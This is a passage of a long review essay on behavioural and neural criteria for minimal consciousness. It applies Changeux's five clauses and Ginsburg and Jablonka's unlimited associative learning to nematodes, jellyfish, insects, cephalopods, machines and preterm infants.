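Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, identified another limit. At the time, nobody had shown that *C. elegans* could learn about a combination of stimuli, as some animals do when they learn that two stimuli together bring food although each alone brings something unpleasant. The worm seemed to link each feature to the outcome separately. They also held that nematodes can strengthen only innate, stereotyped actions, so a worm could learn when to turn but not a new way of moving.

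The butanone and salt experiments satisfy a loose version of the clause on approach and avoidance, because past experience changes what the worm approaches. The strict version requires something like the devaluation test, in which a mouse presses a lever less once the food it brings has lost its value, and none of these worm experiments included one. Training might have made butanone more attractive without leaving the worm any memory of what the smell had signalled.

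Exploration gives a similar result. Jesse Gray, Joseph Hill and Bargmann reported in 2005 that a worm taken off its food spends about 15 minutes reversing and making sharp turns, which keeps it near where it last had food. After that it turns less and travels further. In 2004, Thomas Hills and colleagues abolished this local search by killing the worm's eight dopamine neurons. Exposing worms with faulty dopamine signalling to dopamine beforehand restored it. This resembles the rescue of slow exploration in the beta-2 knockout mice, where the restored receptors also acted on a dopamine system. Adam Calhoun, Sreekanth Chalasani and colleagues found in 2015 that the worm's search also depends on how variable its food supply had been.

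But the worm only turns more often, which would keep any moving thing near its starting point. It does not go back to where the food was. Andrew Barron and Colin Klein used this behaviour in 2016 to argue against consciousness in nematodes. They pointed out that hungry rodents, ants and bees travel to places where they found food before, while hungry nematodes just move about more. They saw no evidence that nematodes actively look for anything beyond their immediate surroundings.

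The five clauses are most convincing when a single representation satisfies all of them, and the worm does worst on this point. These experiments do not show that its memory of butanone shapes its local search. Its record of recent food does shape the search, but does not specify which way to crawl. The worm seems to have separate mechanisms, each of which just about satisfies one clause.

### Jellyfish and sea anemones

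Jellyfish and sea anemones have nets of neurons and no central brain. According to Farisco and colleagues, researchers can record spontaneously active neurons even in jellyfish and hydra, a small freshwater relative. They attribute this activity to a simple molecular circuit of two fluctuating channels, found throughout the animal world. Pacemakers of this kind drive a jellyfish's swimming pulses. If such pulses count as spontaneous movement, almost every animal with neurons meets the criterion's first clause.

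The best evidence of learning in a jellyfish comes from the Caribbean box jellyfish, which hunts among mangrove roots and judges the distance of a root by how dark the root looks against the water. In 2023 Jan Bielecki, Anders Garm and colleagues put these jellyfish in a round tank with pale grey bars on the wall, which looked like distant roots but were close. At first the jellyfish often bumped into the wall. After seven and a half minutes they were keeping about 50% further away from it, hitting it half as often, and making four times as many successful turns to avoid it.

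The researchers then isolated the small eye-bearing structures, each with about a thousand neurons, and moved grey bars in front of them. The palest bars produced no response until the researchers paired them with weak electrical pulses that imitated a collision. After this training, the bars alone triggered the nerve signal that makes a whole jellyfish swerve. A detached eye structure could therefore learn the association.

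The jellyfish probably learned a new threshold for how pale a bar has to be before it is safe to ignore. That would count as a representation only on the loose reading. The team did not establish how long the learning lasts, so we don't know whether the jellyfish meet the clause on long-term memory. Getting better at avoiding walls also doesn't necessarily mean that they are looking for information.

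Also in 2023, Gaëlle Botton-Amiot, Pedro Martinez and Simon Sprecher repeatedly paired a light with an electric shock in starlet sea anemones, which spend most of their lives with their bodies buried in mud. In another case of learned avoidance, the anemones began to contract in response to the light alone, while animals in the control groups did not.

### Fruit flies

A fruit fly has about 140,000 neurons in its brain and comes much closer to the mouse. In 2007 Alexander Maye, Björn Brembs and colleagues tethered flies inside a plain white drum and measured their attempts to turn. The flies kept turning with nothing to react to, and the timing of the turns did not look like random noise, which suggested that the fly's brain actively generates them. Tim Tully and colleagues had already shown in 1994 that flies have long-term memory. They trained flies to associate a smell with electric shocks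 in ten sessions separated by rests, and the flies still avoided the smell a week later.

In 2011 Tyler Ofstad, Charles Zuker and Michael Reiser adapted the water maze for flies. They put flies on a floor heated to 36°C with one cool tile at 25°C. The flies could not see which tile was cool, but patterns on the surrounding wall indicated its position. Between trials the researchers moved the cool tile and the patterns together, so the flies could not find it by repeating a fixed series of turns. Over ten trials the flies found the tile faster. When the researchers then heated the whole floor, the flies searched where the patterns indicated the cool tile should have been.

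In 2017 Irene Kim and Michael Dickinson studied what a hungry fly does after it finds a drop of sugar. The fly walks away in loops and keeps returning to the spot, even in the dark, so it must be keeping track of its own movements. A worm also searches near food it has just lost, but it doesn't behave as though it knows where the food was, which is the clearest difference between the two animals.

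Flies also do well on a version of Koch's delay test. Dhruv Grover and colleagues reported in 2022 that flies can learn to link a visual pattern with heat when a gap separates the two, and that distractions interfere with the brain activity that bridges the gap. Farisco and colleagues cite this work when they include *Drosophila*, the fruit fly's genus, among biological systems that are "probably conscious", though at different levels. They do not say which level the fly is at. The obvious choice is the lowest level, with the mouse, although the two animals' last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and had nothing like a mouse's cortex.

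### Single cells

Some single cells meet parts of the criterion without any neurons. *Stentor*, a trumpet-shaped cell that lives in ponds, contracts when something jolts it. Around 1970 David Wood showed that it contracts less often if the jolts continue, and that the change can last for hours. This is habituation, a fading response to a harmless stimulus. In 2016 Romain Boisseau, David Vogel and Audrey Dussutour found it in the slime mould *Physarum*, a giant cell with many nuclei. To reach food, the slime mould had to cross a bridge that contained quinine or caffeine, which it normally avoids. Over several days it came to cross almost as readily as it would a plain bridge, and after a break it became slow again. It had habituated only to the substance it had met, so fatigue alone does not explain the change.

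The slime mould also explores, and it keeps a record outside its body of where it has been. It leaves slime behind as it moves and tends to avoid ground that already has slime on it. In 2012 Chris Reid and colleagues placed slime moulds in a U-shaped trap with sugar beyond the closed end. On clean ground, 96% of them reached the sugar. When the researchers had already covered the ground with slime, so that a new trail could not guide them, only 33% did. The trail persists and guides later movement, so on a very loose reading it would count as a stored representation, even though it is outside the body.

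| | Moves spontaneously | Forms representations | Long-term memory | Approach and avoidance from memory | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nematode worm | Yes | Loose reading only | At least 16 hours | Loose reading only | Loose reading only |
| Box jellyfish | Yes | Loose reading only | Not shown | Loose reading only | Not shown |
| Fruit fly | Yes | Yes | At least a week | Yes | Yes |
| Slime mould | Yes | Very loose reading only | Days, for habituation | Very loose reading only | Partly, with its slime trail |

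The dispute over what a representation is affects every column except the first, spontaneous movement. It affects the memory column, even though the durations there are measurements, because Changeux's criterion requires the animal to store representations. On a strict reading, a worm that keeps only a changed preference for 16 hours would fail that clause too, and would meet only the requirement for spontaneous movement. The fly passes on either reading, though its week-long memory was for a smell and the searches relied on memory for places. A single experiment in which a fly used the same place memory days later would make the case more straightforward.

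### The small-network argument

If "representation" is read loosely, a worm with 302 neurons is minimally conscious. If that seems wrong, the criterion needs a stricter reading of its clauses or an extra condition.

In 2007 Michael Herzog, Michael Esfeld and Wulfram Gerstner published a general form of this problem, which they called the small network argument. Researchers propose that consciousness consists in some feature of brain processing, such as feedback between neurons, memory or the integration of information. Most of these features can be found in a network of a handful of neurons, which few people would call conscious. So either such a network is conscious or the feature is not sufficient for consciousness.

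A device with a dozen or so sensors and artificial neurons would probably meet all five clauses of Changeux's criterion on the loose reading. One neuron that fires rhythmically could produce spontaneous movement. Two sensors could respond to light and to a chemical, and an adjustable connection could store which of them had come with "food" and steer the device towards it. Another neuron that stays active for a while after the food disappears could make the device turn more often, as the worm does.

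The workspace theory faces the same difficulty. *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) describes a network that meets the theory's functional criteria for consciousness. It has two peripheral neurons and a small workspace whose neurons feed back to one another. When Changeux and his colleagues simulated a workspace in 1998, they said their simple model was not meant to describe a conscious workspace exhaustively. This caveat is reasonable, but it leaves open which features of a conscious workspace the simulation lacks.

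### Accepting that the worm is conscious

Some researchers would accept the result, and a few would go much further. *Biomolecular Basis of Cellular Consciousness via Subcellular Nanobrains* attributes consciousness to cells and some of the structures inside them, and mentions that *C. elegans* changes its physiology by recalling unpleasant experiences. On that view, a conscious worm is no problem, but the five clauses are of little use because an organism could be conscious without meeting most of them.

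A more moderate argument appeals to the function of feelings. Fitch, Allen and Roskies (2025), in *The evolutionary functions of consciousness*, suggest that the painfulness of pain might be necessary for an animal to learn to avoid the place where it was hurt. If so, learned avoidance would be evidence of feeling, and the worm would be a candidate for consciousness because it learns to avoid harmful bacteria. But a dozen artificial units can also learn to avoid something, presumably without feeling. Animals might still learn avoidance through feeling, or feeling might be necessary only for more flexible kinds of avoidance, which the worm has not shown.

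If we accept that worms meet the criterion, they would share the lowest level with mice despite large differences in what the two can remember and combine. Knowing that an animal is at that level would then tell us little about it. It would also be rash to give worms the same protections as mice only because they share a level.

### Adding integration, wakefulness or feeling

The obvious conditions to add to the criterion are Changeux's own two fundamentals, global integration and changes in vigilance. The worm does better on both than one might expect.

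In 2016 Dipon Ghosh, Michael Nitabach and colleagues surrounded worms with a ring of concentrated solution that could dry them out, and placed an attractive food smell outside it. Well-fed worms were reluctant to cross, and hungry worms were more willing. The researchers identified a neuron that normally makes the worm's sensory cells more sensitive to the barrier, and found that hunger suppresses this effect. The worm's decision therefore combines a smell, a danger and a bodily need, and a signal from deeper in the nervous system adjusts the senses. This looks much like the tests of integration in mice, in which researchers make two wants compete.

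Excluding the worm would take a more demanding kind of integration. *Multilevel development of cognitive abilities in an artificial neural network* (Volzhenin, Changeux and Dumas, 2022) gives some idea of what Changeux has in mind. It describes a simulated network with three levels. The first processes sensory input locally and the second combines information from across the network, and the paper regards both as nonconscious. Only the third, modelled on the global neuronal workspace, is meant to correspond to conscious processing, and it must keep a representation active after the stimulus has gone. So global integration is not sufficient for consciousness in Changeux's own model. But a computer can run the third level too, and Volzhenin and colleagues tested it with learning across a time gap, the kind of task that Changeux had thought an insufficient test of consciousness in animals.

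Wakefulness is even less help, since sleep-like states are so widespread. In 2017 Annika Nichols, Zimmer and colleagues recorded brain activity in worms during a sleep-like state and found that most of the neurons active in a waking worm fell quiet together. Because this change spans the whole brain, the worm arguably meets even the stricter version of the vigilance requirement. Rashmi Chandra, Noelle L'Etoile and colleagues found in 2023 that worms need sleep after training to keep a memory of a smell. Ravi Nath and colleagues found in 2017 that the upside-down jellyfish *Cassiopea* pulses about 58 times a minute by day and 39 at night, and responds more slowly when disturbed at night.

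Adding feeling to the criterion would rule out mere mechanisms, but researchers would then need to know whether the worm feels anything before they could apply a criterion meant to help them find out. A behavioural stand-in for feeling is easier to test. Farisco and colleagues argue that a system cannot learn unless it prefers some stimuli to others, and they describe evaluation as a selective response to reward signals. A worm evaluates in this sense, because its preference for butanone depends on what the smell was paired with, and its dopamine neurons respond to food. If evaluation has to feel like something, though, these responses are not enough to show it.

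A strict reading of "representation" is therefore the most promising way to separate the worm from the mouse, and it needs no new clause in the criterion. It includes the fly and any other animal that can return to a place from memory. It does not fully answer the small-network argument, because a robot with a map can do so too.

### Artificial systems

In 2024, Farisco and colleagues allowed that artificial systems may reach minimal consciousness. They thought such systems, including brain-inspired hardware, might also have some features of recursive consciousness, but that nobody could yet implement self-consciousness or reflective consciousness. The abilities they listed were sustained working memory, global integration and decision making. Their assessment applied to the technology of 2024 and was cautious even then. They recommended not using the word "consciousness" for both humans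 and machines for the time being, and asked researchers to specify which level they meant.

In the ALIUS Bulletin interview *Consciousness*, from the same year, Changeux expected that simulations of conscious processing might have some success in future, but added that "silicons are not proteins". Machines would still lack the pharmacology of a real brain, so no drug could alter their consciousness as it alters ours. None of the five clauses concerns proteins or drugs, so a machine could meet all of them and still lack something that Changeux considers important.

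His co-authors have since moved from ranking consciousness by level towards describing it along separate dimensions. In *Preliminaries to artificial consciousness* (2025), Evers, Farisco and colleagues distinguished awareness from phenomenal consciousness. By awareness they mean selecting relevant information and using it intentionally to reach goals. Farisco thinks engineers can already build awareness in this sense, for example in a robot that corrects its own behaviour as circumstances change, but he regards subjective experience as an obstacle. Most of the minimal-consciousness criterion concerns awareness rather than phenomenal consciousness.

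Farisco and Evers have also become more doubtful about behavioural evidence in machines. The Centre for Research Ethics & Bioethics' *How to tell if AI has feelings* summarises their 2025 article on what they call the gaming problem. Developers train many AI systems on human-generated data to reflect human traits, so signs of feeling in the output may only reflect the training. A worm that searches for lost food has not been trained to imitate another animal, so its search is stronger evidence of feeling than the same behaviour in a machine built to reproduce it. Evers has since gone further. Uppsala University's *Artificial consciousness* (2026) reports her argument that there is no independent empirical evidence that machines could be conscious, and that logic can neither affirm nor rule out the possibility.

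Other workspace researchers have judged language models more favorably. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), who worked with Changeux on the theory, concluded that one such model approximates the functional architecture of conscious processing, but urged caution because it lacks a body and an enduring episodic memory. The model might have something like a workspace, which Changeux's theory treats as the mechanism of consciousness, yet do worse than a worm on two of the five clauses, lasting memory of its own experience and moving about.

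How much meeting the criterion matters depends on what kind of organisation consciousness requires. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, distinguish five levels for describing a system, from its outward behaviour to its relations with its environment. Their model combines the evidence at each level with the weight a person gives that level. For current language models, it gave probabilities of consciousness from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, and they warn against treating this as an established range. Changeux's clauses describe behaviour and information processing, so a machine that met them all would be little evidence of machine consciousness to someone who thinks that consciousness depends on a living body.

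## A stricter test based on open-ended learning

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka propose a stricter test than Changeux's five clauses. An animal passes only if it can learn about an almost endless variety of things, and nobody has shown that a worm can. They also claim more about an animal that passes, because they believe it has experiences as well as abilities.

### A marker modelled on the origin of life

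The argument uses a method from the chemist Tibor Gánti, who wanted to describe the simplest living thing even though biologists disagreed about what life is. He listed features that most biologists would accept as jointly sufficient for life: a boundary, metabolism, stability, stored information, internal regulation, growth, reproduction and death. He then looked for a single capacity that requires all these features, and chose unlimited heredity. A lineage has unlimited heredity if its members can pass on so many possible variations that the lineage could never exhaust them. DNA makes this possible.

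Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2020), in *Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness*, call such a capacity a transition marker, because finding it shows that evolution has completed a major step. Unlimited heredity can mark the transition to life even though viruses have it and many biologists do not count them as alive. Viruses multiply only inside living cells, so a world without life would have no viruses. Similarly, Birch and colleagues argue that an AI system might learn in an open-ended way without feeling anything, but only because conscious animals had built it. They therefore apply their marker only to organisms that evolved.

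For consciousness, they start from eight features that they think most researchers would accept as jointly sufficient for experience. They propose unlimited associative learning as the marker and argue that an animal could not learn in this way without all eight.

| Feature of experience | Why open-ended learning might need it |
|---|---|
| Information is available across the brain | To combine what several senses detect |
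| Separate qualities form whole objects | To learn about a combination of qualities |
| Attention selects some things and excludes others | To pick the combination out from its background |
| Internal states represent the world and the body | To store which things go together |
| Information is integrated over time | To link events into chains |
| Things have a value, which can change | To learn from reward and punishment |
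| The animal acts through a body | To choose actions and learn from their results |
| The animal distinguishes itself from its surroundings | To tell the effects of its own movements from outside events |

One can accept this list without agreeing that any one item on it is necessary for experience. Someone who thinks that all matter is conscious, for example, could accept it but think it includes far more than experience requires.

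The argument's weak point is that Birch and colleagues argue only that open-ended learning needs "some basic form" of each feature. Researchers who accept the eight features as sufficient may be thinking of the rich versions found in people, and might not accept rudimentary ones. Even the worm arguably has a rudimentary form of several when it weighs the smell of food against a dangerous barrier.

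### Limited and unlimited learning in one animal

A honeybee can learn in both ways. When sugar water touches a hungry bee's antennae, the bee extends its proboscis, the tube it drinks through. If a scent regularly comes just before the sugar, the bee starts to extend its proboscis in response to the scent alone. This is limited learning, in which one simple cue comes to trigger a response that the bee already had.

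Now suppose the bee meets a blue disc with yellow spots, unlike anything it has seen before, and finds sugar there but none on plain blue or plain yellow discs. Unlimited associative learning would allow it to do all of the following:

- learn that the new combination brings sugar, although neither colour does so alone
- learn this even if the disc disappears a few seconds before the sugar arrives, which psychologists call trace conditioning
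- become attracted to a new scent that regularly comes before the disc, although the scent itself has never come with sugar (second-order conditioning)
- quickly lose interest in the disc if the sugar is replaced by something bitter

The bee then has a vast number of things it could learn about. If discs differed in ten features, each with five versions, there would be nearly ten million kinds of disc, and second-order conditioning lets the bee link them in chains. The learning counts as unlimited because no bee lives long enough to exhaust the possibilities.

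The definition has become stricter. In 2016, Bronfman and colleagues required learning about combinations, learning about new stimuli, and second-order conditioning. By 2020, the definition also required learning across a time gap and quickly changing a learned value. Jablonka and Ginsburg kept both in their 2025 restatement, *Consciousness*, which groups the abilities slightly differently.

### What honeybees and other insects have learned

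A honeybee's brain has about a million neurons and takes up less than a cubic millimetre. Karl von Frisch, who discovered how bees tell one another where food is by dancing, thought such a brain was "not made for thinking". *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) reviews later experiments that suggest he underestimated it. Bees can learn rules such as "choose the one that matches" with one sense and apply them with another.

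The best evidence about combinations comes from a task called negative patterning. A bee gets sugar after odour A and after odour B, but not after the two together, so it has to respond to each odour and ignore the mixture. It could not do this by adding up what it had learned about each one. Suppose the bee responds whenever the total attraction exceeds some positive threshold *t*. The attractions of A and B must then each exceed *t*, so their sum exceeds 2*t*, but to ignore the mixture the bee needs a total of no more than *t*. It must therefore treat the mixture as something different from its parts, and honeybees learn to do so. Durrieu, Wystrach and colleagues reported that flies can too in *Fruit flies can learn non-elemental olfactory discriminations* (2020).

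Positive patterning, in which only the mixture brings a reward, is less convincing. An animal can succeed by adding the effects of the two odours, because each can fall short of the threshold for responding while the two together exceed it. Bronfman and colleagues nevertheless used a task of this form as an example of learning about a combination. *Rapid expansion and visual specialisation of learning and memory centres* reports that two species of tropical butterfly learned positive patterning with coloured feeders. This result is weak evidence that they have the ability the theory requires.

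Researchers have also traced these abilities to the mushroom bodies, paired structures in the insect brain that combine information from several senses. *Olfactory learning without the mushroom bodies* describes a computer model of a bee's brain without these structures. The model solved positive patterning but not negative patterning. *Bimodal Patterning Discrimination in Harnessed Honey Bees* cites an experiment suggesting that real bees need their mushroom bodies for both. The paper's own experiment tested mixtures of a colour and an odour, which are harder to interpret because bees notice odours more readily than colours and may learn about the parts separately.

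Bees can revise what they have learned. In reversal learning, odour A first comes with sugar and odour B does not, and then the two are swapped. *GABAergic feedback signaling into the calyces of the mushroom bodies* confirmed that bees cannot learn the swap when an anaesthetic blocks their mushroom bodies, although they can still learn two unrelated pairs of odours in succession. Reversal learning and negative patterning therefore both depend on the mushroom bodies, which fits Birch and colleagues' claim that the parts of unlimited learning form a natural cluster with shared mechanisms.

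Other experiments have shown second-order conditioning with odours in bees and flies. In *Roles of octopaminergic and dopaminergic neurons in appetitive and aversive memory recall*, crickets that had learned about an odour transferred its value to a visual pattern. There is also evidence that bees can learn across a time gap, but those experiments used odours, and it is hard to be sure an odour has completely gone when the sugar arrives.

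Nobody has tested all the components of unlimited learning in one task. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* (Birch, 2019) calls it premature to conclude that honeybees are probably capable of such learning, because the experiments on their second-order conditioning used single odours, and different experiments showed that they learn about new combinations. A bee might use separate mechanisms for the two, neither of which amounts to unlimited learning. Birch and colleagues later admitted that rats, rabbits, pigeons and goldfish haven't been tested on everything in one task either, although they thought it very plausible that these animals would pass.

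### Octopuses and cuttlefish

The evidence on cephalopods is weaker still. In one experiment, octopuses learned not to attack a red ball after receiving electric shocks, but went on approaching white balls of the same shape. An octopus could do this by learning about brightness alone, without combining it with shape, although Ginsburg and Jablonka's supporters can point out that the octopuses were not simply avoiding balls. *Designing Brains for Pain* adds that researchers found that the circuit behind this kind of learning fitted a simple model in which signals pass in one direction, with none of the feedback that many theories of consciousness require.

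A 2007 experiment by Lauren Hvorecny, Jean Boal and colleagues is better evidence about combinations. They trained octopuses and cuttlefish in two mazes with different layouts, where the correct escape route depended on the maze. Six of ten octopuses learned both. An octopus that had learned only that one route was good would have failed in one of the mazes. The experiment did not include second-order conditioning, so cephalopods, like bees, have shown only some of the abilities the test requires.

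### Which groups pass, and when the ability evolved

| Group | Verdict | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Vertebrates | Probably pass | Separate tests of several parts in mammals, birds and fish |
| Some arthropods, including honeybees and fruit flies | Probably pass | Negative patterning and second-order conditioning, in separate tests |
| Octopuses, squid and cuttlefish | Probably pass | Learning that depends on context, and complex navigation |
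| Land snails | Uncertain | Second-order conditioning, but little evidence about combinations |
| Sea slugs, nematodes, flatworms and segmented worms | No evidence that they pass | Only simpler learning found so far |

These verdicts come from Ginsburg, Jablonka and their co-authors, though they have stated some of them more firmly. In *Consciousness*, Jablonka and Ginsburg write that all tested vertebrates have the ability. This is reasonable if evidence for parts of the ability counts as evidence for the whole, an inference Birch questioned.

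They infer the date from fossils. Brain structures that support this learning in living vertebrates and arthropods appear in fossils from the Cambrian period, roughly 540 to 485 million years ago, when most of the main animal groups arose. Octopuses and their relatives appeared about 250 million years later. Consciousness would then have evolved two or three times, depending on whether vertebrates and arthropods inherited the ability from a common ancestor. But a fossil can preserve the shape of a brain without showing what the animal could learn, so the date depends on the assumption that similar structures supported similar learning.

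Ginsburg and Jablonka also think learning helped cause the burst of evolution in the Cambrian. Predators that could learn to recognise new prey would have put pressure on prey to hide or escape, and prey that learned would have put pressure on predators in turn. In 2020 they and Birch conceded that no experiment could test this directly and proposed testing a side effect instead. An animal that learns from partial cues will often flee from harmless things, so mechanisms for forgetting and for limiting stress should have evolved alongside learning.

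In 2025 Jablonka and Ginsburg added a different kind of evidence, which they call mental selection. A stick insect that resembles a twig in colour, shape, texture and movement could have evolved only if its predators could compare all these features. Male peacock spiders wave patterned flaps and vibrate in front of females, who must be able to judge the whole performance. Such traits are good evidence that the predators and females could discriminate between complex patterns. But they are evidence that these animals felt anything only if such discrimination requires experience, so they cannot independently confirm the theory.

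### Insect brains and the vertebrate midbrain

Andrew Barron and Colin Klein argued in 2016 that nematodes are not conscious but insects are. Their case for insects does not rely on open-ended learning. They started from the work of the neuroscientist Björn Merker, who studied the vertebrate midbrain, a region beneath the cortex. Merker argued that the midbrain and nearby structures combine information about where things are, how the body is moving and what the animal needs into a single model of the animal in its surroundings, which helps it decide what to do next. Barron and Klein took such a model to be enough for experience.

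They then argued that an insect's brain performs the same functions with different structures. Its central complex tracks the insect's orientation and movement, while the mushroom bodies contribute memories and help determine what matters at the moment. The jewel wasp's sting illustrates the central complex's role. The wasp injects venom into an area of a cockroach's brain that includes this structure. The cockroach can still walk but rarely starts on its own, and the wasp leads it away by an antenna.

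This argument can apply to an insect that nobody has trained, because it depends on how the brain is organised. But its first step is disputed. People with blindsight usually have an intact midbrain, which probably helps them locate objects they report not seeing. If so, the midbrain can guide action towards an object without the person experiencing that object. Barron and Klein could reply that these patients are still conscious, and that losing one kind of experience does not show that the midbrain produces none. That reply is fair, but they would still need independent evidence that the midbrain model is sufficient for experience, and this evidence cannot come from insects.

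### Basic arousal before complex learning

Others think feeling came before sophisticated learning. Newen and Montemayor (2025), in *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, argue that the earliest experiences were alarms such as pain, hunger and breathlessness, a level they call basic arousal. An animal at this level feels good or bad but can't direct its attention, and it has simple associative learning and short-term memory. Directed attention came later, at their second level, general alertness, and made more flexible learning possible. Their third level, reflexive consciousness, adds thought about one's own mind or another's.

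On this account, pain improves on a reflex. A person who touches a hot stove pulls away before feeling anything, but the pain that follows makes the person keep away from the stove and protect the hand while it heals. It may also teach the person to avoid the stove after a single burn. These benefits are plausible, but a persistent, unfelt signal could provide some of them too, so they do not establish that pain came first.

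Newen and Montemayor's other evidence concerns brains without a working cortex. Children born without most of their cortex seem to show comfort and distress, and cats could still learn a simple visual choice in a maze after surgeons removed their cortex. In a 2020 experiment, researchers anaesthetised macaques and electrically stimulated part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. The monkeys woke and reacted to touch and other stimuli, but became unresponsive again when the stimulation stopped. Newen and Montemayor take this as evidence that basic arousal does not need the cortex. The experiment supports that claim only weakly, because the monkeys had a cortex and the researchers concluded that the thalamus affected consciousness by controlling the cortex.

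According to Jablonka and Ginsburg, Walter Veit and Louis Irwin hold a similar view, that felt evaluation with a sense of self is enough for consciousness. Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that an animal can have such feelings only if it has all the machinery of unlimited learning. This is their main disagreement with Newen and Montemayor. If a fish could feel pain but learn only simple associations, basic arousal would be possible without the marker. This is hard to test in living fish, because the most studied species seem capable of more than simple learning.

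### Whether the learning requires experience

People can learn about things they do not consciously perceive. Birch describes a 2014 study in which Ottmar Lipp and colleagues showed people pictures they did not consciously see, and followed certain pictures with a shock. The participants' skin began to react to those pictures as though they expected the shock. Rats can learn to avoid shocks to a leg even after researchers have cut the spinal cord so that no signal from the leg reaches the brain.

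These results rule out simple learning as a marker of consciousness and cast doubt on parts of the stricter test. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues argued that learning about new combinations requires awareness, citing an older finding that people learn about hidden angry faces but not about hidden flowers or mushrooms. The wallaby result makes this harder to defend, because a picture of a wallaby is new to most people and made up of several features. Another study, by Ryan Scott and colleagues, suggested that people can link a spoken name to a picture of a profession without being aware of either.

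None of these experiments included second-order conditioning, so none showed the full package operating without awareness. When Birch reviewed the evidence in 2019, he knew of no experiment that had looked for it. He also pointed out that second-order conditioning alone might require awareness. In that case, the criterion would not need the rest of the package, and some snails would meet it.

Birch and colleagues propose several tests in humans, who can say what they experienced:

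- When masking prevents people from seeing a stimulus, they should be unable to learn about it in the unlimited way, although simpler learning may survive.
- People with blindsight should show the same pattern for objects in the blind part of their visual field.
- Whatever brain activity accompanies conscious perception should also accompany the availability of a stimulus for unlimited learning.

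If people passed the full test on stimuli they had not experienced, that would seriously undermine the theory. Experience might still make the learning faster or more reliable, but the learning would no longer prove that experience was present. If people failed, that would support the theory, but it would not by itself show that a bee needs experience for the same task. Birch and colleagues therefore also predict that conditions like masking will disrupt unlimited learning in animals but not simpler learning. Finding that pattern in bees would greatly strengthen the comparison with humans.

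Some researchers would remain unconvinced. On higher-order theories, a state is conscious only if the animal represents itself as being in that state, and none of the eight features requires this. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey distinguishes using information intelligently from feeling. Fitch and colleagues describe his work with Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been removed but who learned to use vision to guide her behaviour. Humphrey thinks she did so without visual experience, and limits phenomenal consciousness to mammals and birds.

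Jablonka and Ginsburg reply that unlimited learning already includes the sense of self that Humphrey considers essential. Helen's behaviour does not refute them, since using vision skilfully is different from second-order learning about new combinations. But their reply works only if the eight features are sufficient for feeling, which Humphrey denies.

### What failing the test would mean

Birch and colleagues offer unlimited learning as a positive marker, so passing the test is evidence of consciousness, but an animal that fails may still be conscious. Even in species that pass, individuals may be conscious without being able to learn in this way, as Ginsburg and Jablonka accept for newborns.

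An animal may also appear to fail only because nobody has run the right experiment. In 2016 Bronfman and colleagues searched the literature and found no reliable case of associative learning in jellyfish, sea anemones and their relatives. Seven years later researchers demonstrated it in both a box jellyfish and a sea anemone, though neither animal came close to passing the full test.

Jablonka and Ginsburg sometimes make the stronger claim. In *Consciousness* they write that simpler associative learning does not entail consciousness, which is consistent with a positive marker. But they also describe the world before unlimited learning as one in which nothing could be felt. They would need evidence that simpler animals lack experience, which a positive marker cannot provide. The fossil evidence can at most give a latest date for the first experiences, so some earlier animal may have felt pain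 or hunger.

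## Fetuses and preterm infants: connections, wakefulness and pain

Preterm infants are too young to pass tests of unlimited associative learning, so these tests cannot show whether the infants feel anything. For the weeks before full term, researchers instead study the brain's growth, electrical activity and blood supply, and how infants react to needles. They continue the count of weeks of pregnancy after a preterm birth, so an infant born at 24 weeks and tested two weeks later is 26 weeks old.

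### Connections between the thalamus and the cortex

The thalamus passes signals from the eyes, ears and skin to the cortex. Its fibres start growing towards the cortex early in pregnancy but stop in the subplate, a temporary layer just beneath it. Lagercrantz and Changeux estimate that they reach the subplate at about 12–16 weeks. The fibres stay there for about two months while the cortex matures. The subplate can be four times as thick as the developing cortex, according to *The emergence of consciousness* (Lagercrantz, 2014). Fetuses begin to show withdrawal reflexes at about 19 weeks, while the fibres are still in the subplate, but the spinal cord can produce these reflexes without the cortex.

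After about 24 weeks, the fibres grow into the areas of cortex that handle touch, hearing and vision, and into the frontal cortex. They first connect with the deep layers and reach their main destination, the fourth of the cortex's six layers, by full term. Before they grow in, stimulating the skin produces only a long, slow electrical change in the deep layers. Faster responses appear as connections accumulate. Researchers who think experience needs the cortex usually treat the arrival of these fibres as the earliest point at which experience could begin. The fibres allow the cortex to process a touch or a sound, but this doesn't show that the infant feels or hears it.

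Later work has changed this date only slightly. In 2014 Lagercrantz gave 23–25 weeks, and Dominsky and Solt (2026), in *Fetal Pain*, give 23–24 weeks for the first fibres to enter. Growth is gradual, so the exact week probably matters less than the dispute over when the connections start to work. In 2009 Lagercrantz and Changeux wrote that the pathways for pain become functional at around 29–30 weeks, a figure from a 2005 review. But the same paper cites recordings of the cortex responding to needles in infants of 25 weeks. The figure of 29–30 weeks fits better as an estimate of when the cortex begins to respond more maturely.

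### Sleep states and links between the hemispheres

Well-defined sleep states appear at about 32 weeks, according to Lagercrantz and Changeux. In active sleep the fetus moves its eyes rapidly, makes breathing movements and swallows, and its muscles are slack. In quiet sleep its eyes are still and its muscles keep some tension. They suggest that the spontaneous activity of active sleep prepares the brain for the outside world and helps to shape its connections. Without a clear sleep pattern, it is also hard to say that a fetus has woken up. The change is more gradual than a single date implies, since Dominsky and Solt describe electrical patterns typical of wakefulness as increasingly evident between 26 and 30 weeks.

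The last step before term is coordination between the two halves of the brain. Lagercrantz and Changeux report that the rhythms of the two hemispheres become detectably synchronised at about 34 weeks, and that bursts of spontaneous activity do so at about 35 weeks, as long fibres between the hemispheres develop. They take this to mean that the circuits of the global neuronal workspace are established. If the workspace theory is right, information could then spread across the cortex and become conscious.

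That inference seems too generous. EEGs of preterm infants show bursts that coincide in both hemispheres as early as 24–27 weeks, and this synchrony then weakens before it returns. A deeper brain structure could drive both hemispheres at once, so synchrony alone does not show that the cortex is broadcasting information. Jones, Batalle and colleagues (2025), in *Differential maturation of the brain networks*, found no working connection between two major prefrontal regions in any infant younger than 36 weeks. Prefrontal neurons are central to the workspace theory, so the circuits it requires are probably still incomplete at 34 weeks.

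| Development | Lagercrantz and Changeux's date | Other findings |
|---|---|---|
| Thalamic fibres reach the subplate | 12–16 weeks | Subplate active from about 20 weeks |
| Fibres enter the cortex | After 24 weeks | 23–25 weeks |
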